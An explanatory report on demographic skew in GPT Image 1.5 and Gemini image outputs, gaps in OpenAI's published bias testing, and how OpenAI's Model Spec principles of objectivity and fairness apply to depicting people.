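OpenAI released GPT Image 1.5 in December 2025. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested it and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image with four phrases that give no hint of a person's job, sex or race, adding the word "photorealistic" to each. The study collected 400 pictures per phrase from each model, or 1,600 per model, and used DeepFace, a software library for analysing faces, to estimate sex, race and age.

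| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| All four | 70.6% | 6.3% |

The phrases mean nearly the same thing, but OpenAI's model drew almost only men for one and mostly women for another. The overall figure of 70.6% therefore depends heavily on which phrases Balestri chose, and would have been 85% without "someone".

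*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared four generations of the image generator Stable Diffusion and found that this sensitivity to wording increased in newer models. If OpenAI's models have followed the same pattern, audits that use only a few prompts will become less informative.

The wording of the prompt hardly affected the race of the people shown. DeepFace classified 96.9% of the people in GPT Image 1.5's pictures as white, 2.4% as Black, and 0.4% each as Asian and Latino. It classified 95.9% of the people in pictures from Google's model as white. Two years earlier, Google had apologised for forcing variety into pictures where it didn't belong.

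DeepFace can misjudge race, but Balestri also measured skin colour directly, after correcting for the lighting. About nine in ten of the people in GPT Image 1.5's pictures fell into the two lightest of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin. Make-up and lighting still affect such measurements, but the measurements make it unlikely that DeepFace alone produced the result.

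The gap between this 96.9% and the 67% that OpenAI reported for single people in 2025 doesn't show that its models got worse, because the tests differed in almost every way. OpenAI tested an earlier model, and its prompts included jobs such as "a doctor", which may produce a different range of people than "a human being" does. It also sorted the pictures with its own automated evaluation, which may have separated white faces from Latino or Middle Eastern ones differently.

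Balestri also accessed the model through the API of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In ChatGPT, a chat model handles the request first and could add details, so ordinary users may have seen more varied people than Balestri did. A similar difference between the website and the API probably explains why audits of DALL-E 2 disagreed.

The choice of measure also matters. If we calculate the entropy for sex separately for each of Balestri's four prompts, the average is about 0.57, more than twice what OpenAI reported for the 2025 model. On these figures, the later model looks more varied by sex and much less varied by race. To find out whether either difference is real, we would need to run the same prompts through both models in the same way and sort the pictures with the same classifier.

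### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI said in 2025 that it would use entropy and heterogeneous output frequency as key measures of its progress in varying the sex of people in its pictures. It then released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, Images 2.5 in September and Images 2.6 in November. Neither OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 nor its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) includes these measures, any breakdown of people by sex or race, or the test for historical mistakes.

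Both reports focus on pictures that break OpenAI's rules. For Images 2.5, the company tested prompts designed to produce sexual, violent, hateful or otherwise forbidden images, and found that between 1% and 1.5% of the prompts got an unsafe picture past its safeguards. Such tests can't detect a skewed default, such as showing most doctors as white men, because those pictures don't break any rules.

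OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page describes the system card for Images 2.6 as covering capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance. The card may or may not include demographic tests. OpenAI may still run its old tests privately, but without published results for Images 2.0 and 2.5, outsiders can't tell whether the more diverse training examples it planned in 2025 had any effect.

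Images 2.0 also introduced a "thinking" mode, which can reason about a request and search the web before drawing. This could improve historical accuracy, but OpenAI did not report testing whether it does. Wan and colleagues had made DALL-E 3 more accurate by adding facts from Wikipedia to its prompts, so looking up who took part in an event might also help. It might even help the model accurately depict mixed groups, which OpenAI's 2025 test didn't cover.

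Two independent studies, *BAFIS* and Balestri's, tested older OpenAI models, and there appears to be no public audit of Images 2.0 or its successors. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If one in a hundred came from a request for a person that didn't specify demographics, the models' defaults would shape 40 million images a week.

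Repeating OpenAI's original comparison has also become harder. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) reported that OpenAI would retire DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 on 12 May 2026 but keep GPT Image 1.5 available through the API. Researchers can still compare GPT Image 1.5 with its successors, but for DALL-E 3 they have to rely on saved pictures.

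## What does OpenAI's Model Spec say about objectivity and fairness between groups?

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave. Two of its principles apply to pictures of people. The model should approach questions objectively unless a user or developer asks for something else, and it should treat groups fairly regardless of what anyone asks. Together, these principles nearly determine how the model should depict "the founding fathers", but they leave open how it should depict "a nurse", and OpenAI appears never to have written a rule for such requests.

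### What the Spec covers

OpenAI published a first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024 and described it in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) as setting out how its models should behave in ChatGPT and the API. The newest version dates from 29 October 2026.

The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI acknowledged in the February 2025 version that the models in its products did not yet fully reflect it, and the company still said so in October 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. The Spec is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI intends but weak evidence of the images ChatGPT produces.

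OpenAI applies the Spec to the models that power its products, and the October 2025 version gives image generation as an example of a tool the chat model can call. The Spec's principles should therefore govern what the chat model writes to an image tool, but it is less clear whether they also govern the tendencies an image model develops in training.

### Who can override an instruction

OpenAI gives every instruction an authority level, which decides who may override it. The table follows the October 2025 version.

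| Level | Where the instruction comes from | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies | Nobody in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec, its policies or a system message | Only OpenAI |
| Developer | Whoever builds an application on the API, plus some defaults in the Spec | OpenAI; developers can also replace the defaults |
| User | The person making the request, plus some defaults in the Spec | Developers and OpenAI; users can also replace the defaults |
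| Guideline | The Spec | Users and developers, even by implication |

A user can override a user-level default only with an explicit instruction, but context alone can override a guideline. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

Until September 2025, the top level was called Platform and also included OpenAI's system messages. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record the change to a separate Root level above System. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the newest version with the previous one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

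These ranks matter for diversity instructions because OpenAI put the ones for DALL-E 3 in a system prompt. Under the current order, such an instruction would outrank the user, so one requiring varied people in every picture would formally override a request for "a white firefighter". OpenAI can avoid the conflict by limiting the instruction to prompts that don't specify race, but whether that works depends on how well the model recognises those prompts.

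In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI also committed to further transparency in ChatGPT when it significantly changes the model's behaviour, for instance through system messages. Mowshowitz found the principles containing this commitment unchanged a year later. A hidden rewriting step like DALL-E 2's would be hard to reconcile with that promise, though OpenAI warns that the public Spec may not include every detail.

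### From encouraging kindness to upholding fairness

In May 2024, OpenAI's Model Spec gave objectivity and fairness the same standing, as default behaviours. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* reproduces the list of defaults, which includes "Assume an objective point of view" and "Encourage fairness and kindness, and discourage hate". OpenAI meant these defaults as a template for handling conflicts and ranked them below its firm rules.

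The February 2025 version of the Model Spec separated objectivity from fairness. It made objectivity a user-level default and placed "Uphold fairness" at the top level, where users and developers cannot override it. The change from "encourage" to "uphold" was also substantive, because it requires the model to be fair itself rather than just urge users to behave well.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, which are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Fairness is not one of the five, and Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had removed material on kindness. But OpenAI's release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, does not announce a change to the fairness rule, and neither does the longer summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

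Objectivity remains one of the Model Spec's stronger defaults. According to Newsroom America, users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear.

### OpenAI's examples

Under the objectivity principle, the model should state well-supported facts plainly and describe the main views fairly where people disagree about values. On affirmative action, for example, it should explain the arguments without campaigning for a side. OpenAI marks one answer about Independence Day as a violation because of its activist emphasis. Emphasis can slant an answer even if every statement in it is true.

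The objectivity principle does not apply to creative work, so a user can ask for a one-sided speech or a story with a bigoted narrator without first turning it off.

Under the fairness principle, the model should consider relevant context, ignore irrelevant details and judge similar cases by the same standard. In one example, Mike and Maria submit the same proof and should get the same assessment, because a name doesn't affect whether a proof is valid.

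Another of OpenAI's examples is a question about scores by ethnicity on the SAT, an American university admissions test. The model can't answer this question by ignoring ethnicity. Fairness in this sense doesn't require the model to pretend that group averages are equal.

All of these examples involve text. The objectivity and fairness rules don't set demographic shares for images, and OpenAI's notes on the five revisions from September 2025 to October 2026 include no rule about who should appear when a prompt doesn't specify the person's demographics. The Model Spec therefore appears to have no such rule.

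### Three prompts

"The founding fathers" is the easiest case. Under both the objectivity principle and OpenAI's 2025 test for historical mistakes, the image should show white men unless the user asks for a different cast.

The exemption for creative work can be hard to apply to image requests. Two users might type the same three words, one for a history worksheet and the other for a fantasy poster. The worksheet picture is close to a factual answer, while the poster is creative work. Accuracy is the sensible default because a user who wants something else can easily say so, but this is an inference from the Spec's general approach.

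The prompt "a nurse" doesn't refer to a particular person, so a picture of a male nurse isn't a factual error, even though roughly seven in eight registered nurses in the United States are women. Objectivity therefore doesn't determine whether a single picture should show a man or a woman. It might rule out a set of pictures that gave a false impression of the profession, if the user wanted the set to represent the profession.

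Fairness helps more when "a nurse" is compared with "a chief executive". About three in ten American chief executives are women. Suppose the model draws each prompt 20 times:

| Approach | Women among 20 nurses | Women among 20 chief executives | Same standard for both jobs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the American workforce | 17 or 18 | 6 | Yes |
| Draw equal numbers | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Balance only the chief executives | 17 or 18 | 10 | No |

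Consistency is a reason against the last approach, unless some relevant difference between the jobs justifies it, but it isn't a reason to prefer either of the other two. It also makes a model that draws 20 male chief executives in a row hard to defend. If each picture had a 30% chance of showing a woman, that would happen in fewer than one in a thousand sets of 20.

OpenAI's 2025 plan to make defaults reflect the user's location may conflict with its fairness principle. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI states that localisation should never override a principle above the guideline level, except to comply with the law, and fairness is above that level. Users in Lagos and Oslo can therefore fairly receive different depictions of a doctor only if location is relevant context, and not irrelevant in the way Maria's name is to her proof. Treating location as relevant seems more reasonable for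 a generic doctor, but OpenAI's examples don't settle the question.

Using a person's history is riskier. The October 2026 version adds guidance on using past conversations and memories, which Mowshowitz summarises as adjusting to the user without overgeneralising or overriding the details of the request. If a saved memory records that the user's doctor is a woman, a model might draw a woman. But if it inferred the user's ethnicity from a surname and drew a doctor to match, it would be making the sort of assumption the fairness rule is meant to prevent.

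### Tests of ChatGPT's text

OpenAI has tested something close to the Mike and Maria example. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), by Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, compared ChatGPT's answers to the same requests under different user names. The study covered six models and 66 tasks, using names associated with two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. The researchers used a language model to look for harmful stereotypes in the differences, so they could analyse millions of real requests without reading them. Human raters checked that model's judgements on a set of public prompts.

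"First-Person Fairness in Chatbots" found no difference in the overall quality of ChatGPT's answers to users whose names suggested different genders or races. Where a name did change the answer, less than 1% of the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. These stereotypes were more common in longer, open-ended tasks such as writing a story, and most common with GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the older models. Human raters agreed with the language model's judgments about stereotypes more than 90% of the time on gender but less often on race, so the racial results are less certain.

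In one example, an older model was asked for simple projects for "ECE". It suggested early childhood education projects to a user with a woman's name, and electrical and computer engineering projects to a user with a man's name. This closely resembles an under-specified image prompt, because the model used a stereotype to fill in what the abbreviation left open.

But the study concerned the person asking rather than the person depicted, so an image model that drew a male chief executive for both a user named Mike and one named Maria would pass such a test.

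In October 2025 OpenAI published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, which tested its models against the objectivity principle. The test used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with versions ranging from liberal to conservative and from neutral to emotionally charged. Another OpenAI model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

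The models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on charged ones. Strongly charged liberal prompts affected them more than strongly charged conservative ones. OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors.

The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. That figure is less impressive because the total includes recipes, computer code and everything else people ask about. The result on charged prompts is more informative, although OpenAI wrote the test, chose the scoring model and supplied the models being scored. The test also covered only text, so it doesn't measure bias in images, such as pictures of chief executives.

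In March 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented a broader suite of tests for measuring how well models follow the Spec. Guo and Wolfe call the Spec "a north star", which fits OpenAI's admission that its models fall short of it.

In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in several countries, asking them to rank possible answers to questions involving values. Their rankings largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI made several changes to the Spec in September 2025 based on public input. The results give some support to the Spec's general approach, but participants were judging written answers, so the results don't apply to the question of whom a model should draw.

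### Opposing demands

Some critics think a neutral default would itself be unfair. If most chief executives are men partly because companies have passed over women, a model that matches the workforce repeats the result of that discrimination in millions of pictures. Naik and Nushi made a similar point about labour statistics. The argument is strongest for pictures that shape expectations, such as those in a careers leaflet, and weaker when someone wants to illustrate how unequal a profession is.

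OpenAI's fairness principle includes recognising and addressing bias in training data, which goes further than leaving the defaults alone. But bias has to be measured against some standard, and OpenAI hasn't said whether that standard is the workforce as it exists or whether the workforce's inequality is part of the bias. Its 2025 statement that there was no single correct balance didn't settle this.

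The opposite complaint became American policy in July 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Trump's leading example was a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope, the founding fathers and Vikings. The order doesn't name any company, but the description fits Google's Gemini.

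The order and the Spec are consistent on historical figures. They may conflict on prompts like "a nurse", which don't specify race or sex, because the order also criticizes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". A broad reading of that phrase would cover the words OpenAI added to DALL-E 2 prompts in 2022 and the diverse training examples it planned in 2025, and might also cover the reweighting of DALL-E 2's training data. Every image model has defaults, which developers affect whenever they choose data, so the order needs a standard for what counts as an unmanipulated picture, but it doesn't include one.

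The order still allows judgements that the user asks for or can readily see, and it lets companies show their neutrality by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. The Model Spec is one such disclosure, though it would be more useful for pictures if it included a rule about them.

According to the Associated Press, OpenAI replied that its work to make ChatGPT objective already made the product consistent with the order, though it was waiting for detailed guidance. On historical figures, OpenAI could also cite its own test from March 2025. It does not appear to have said whether deliberately drawing more women as chief executives would count as manipulation or as upholding fairness.
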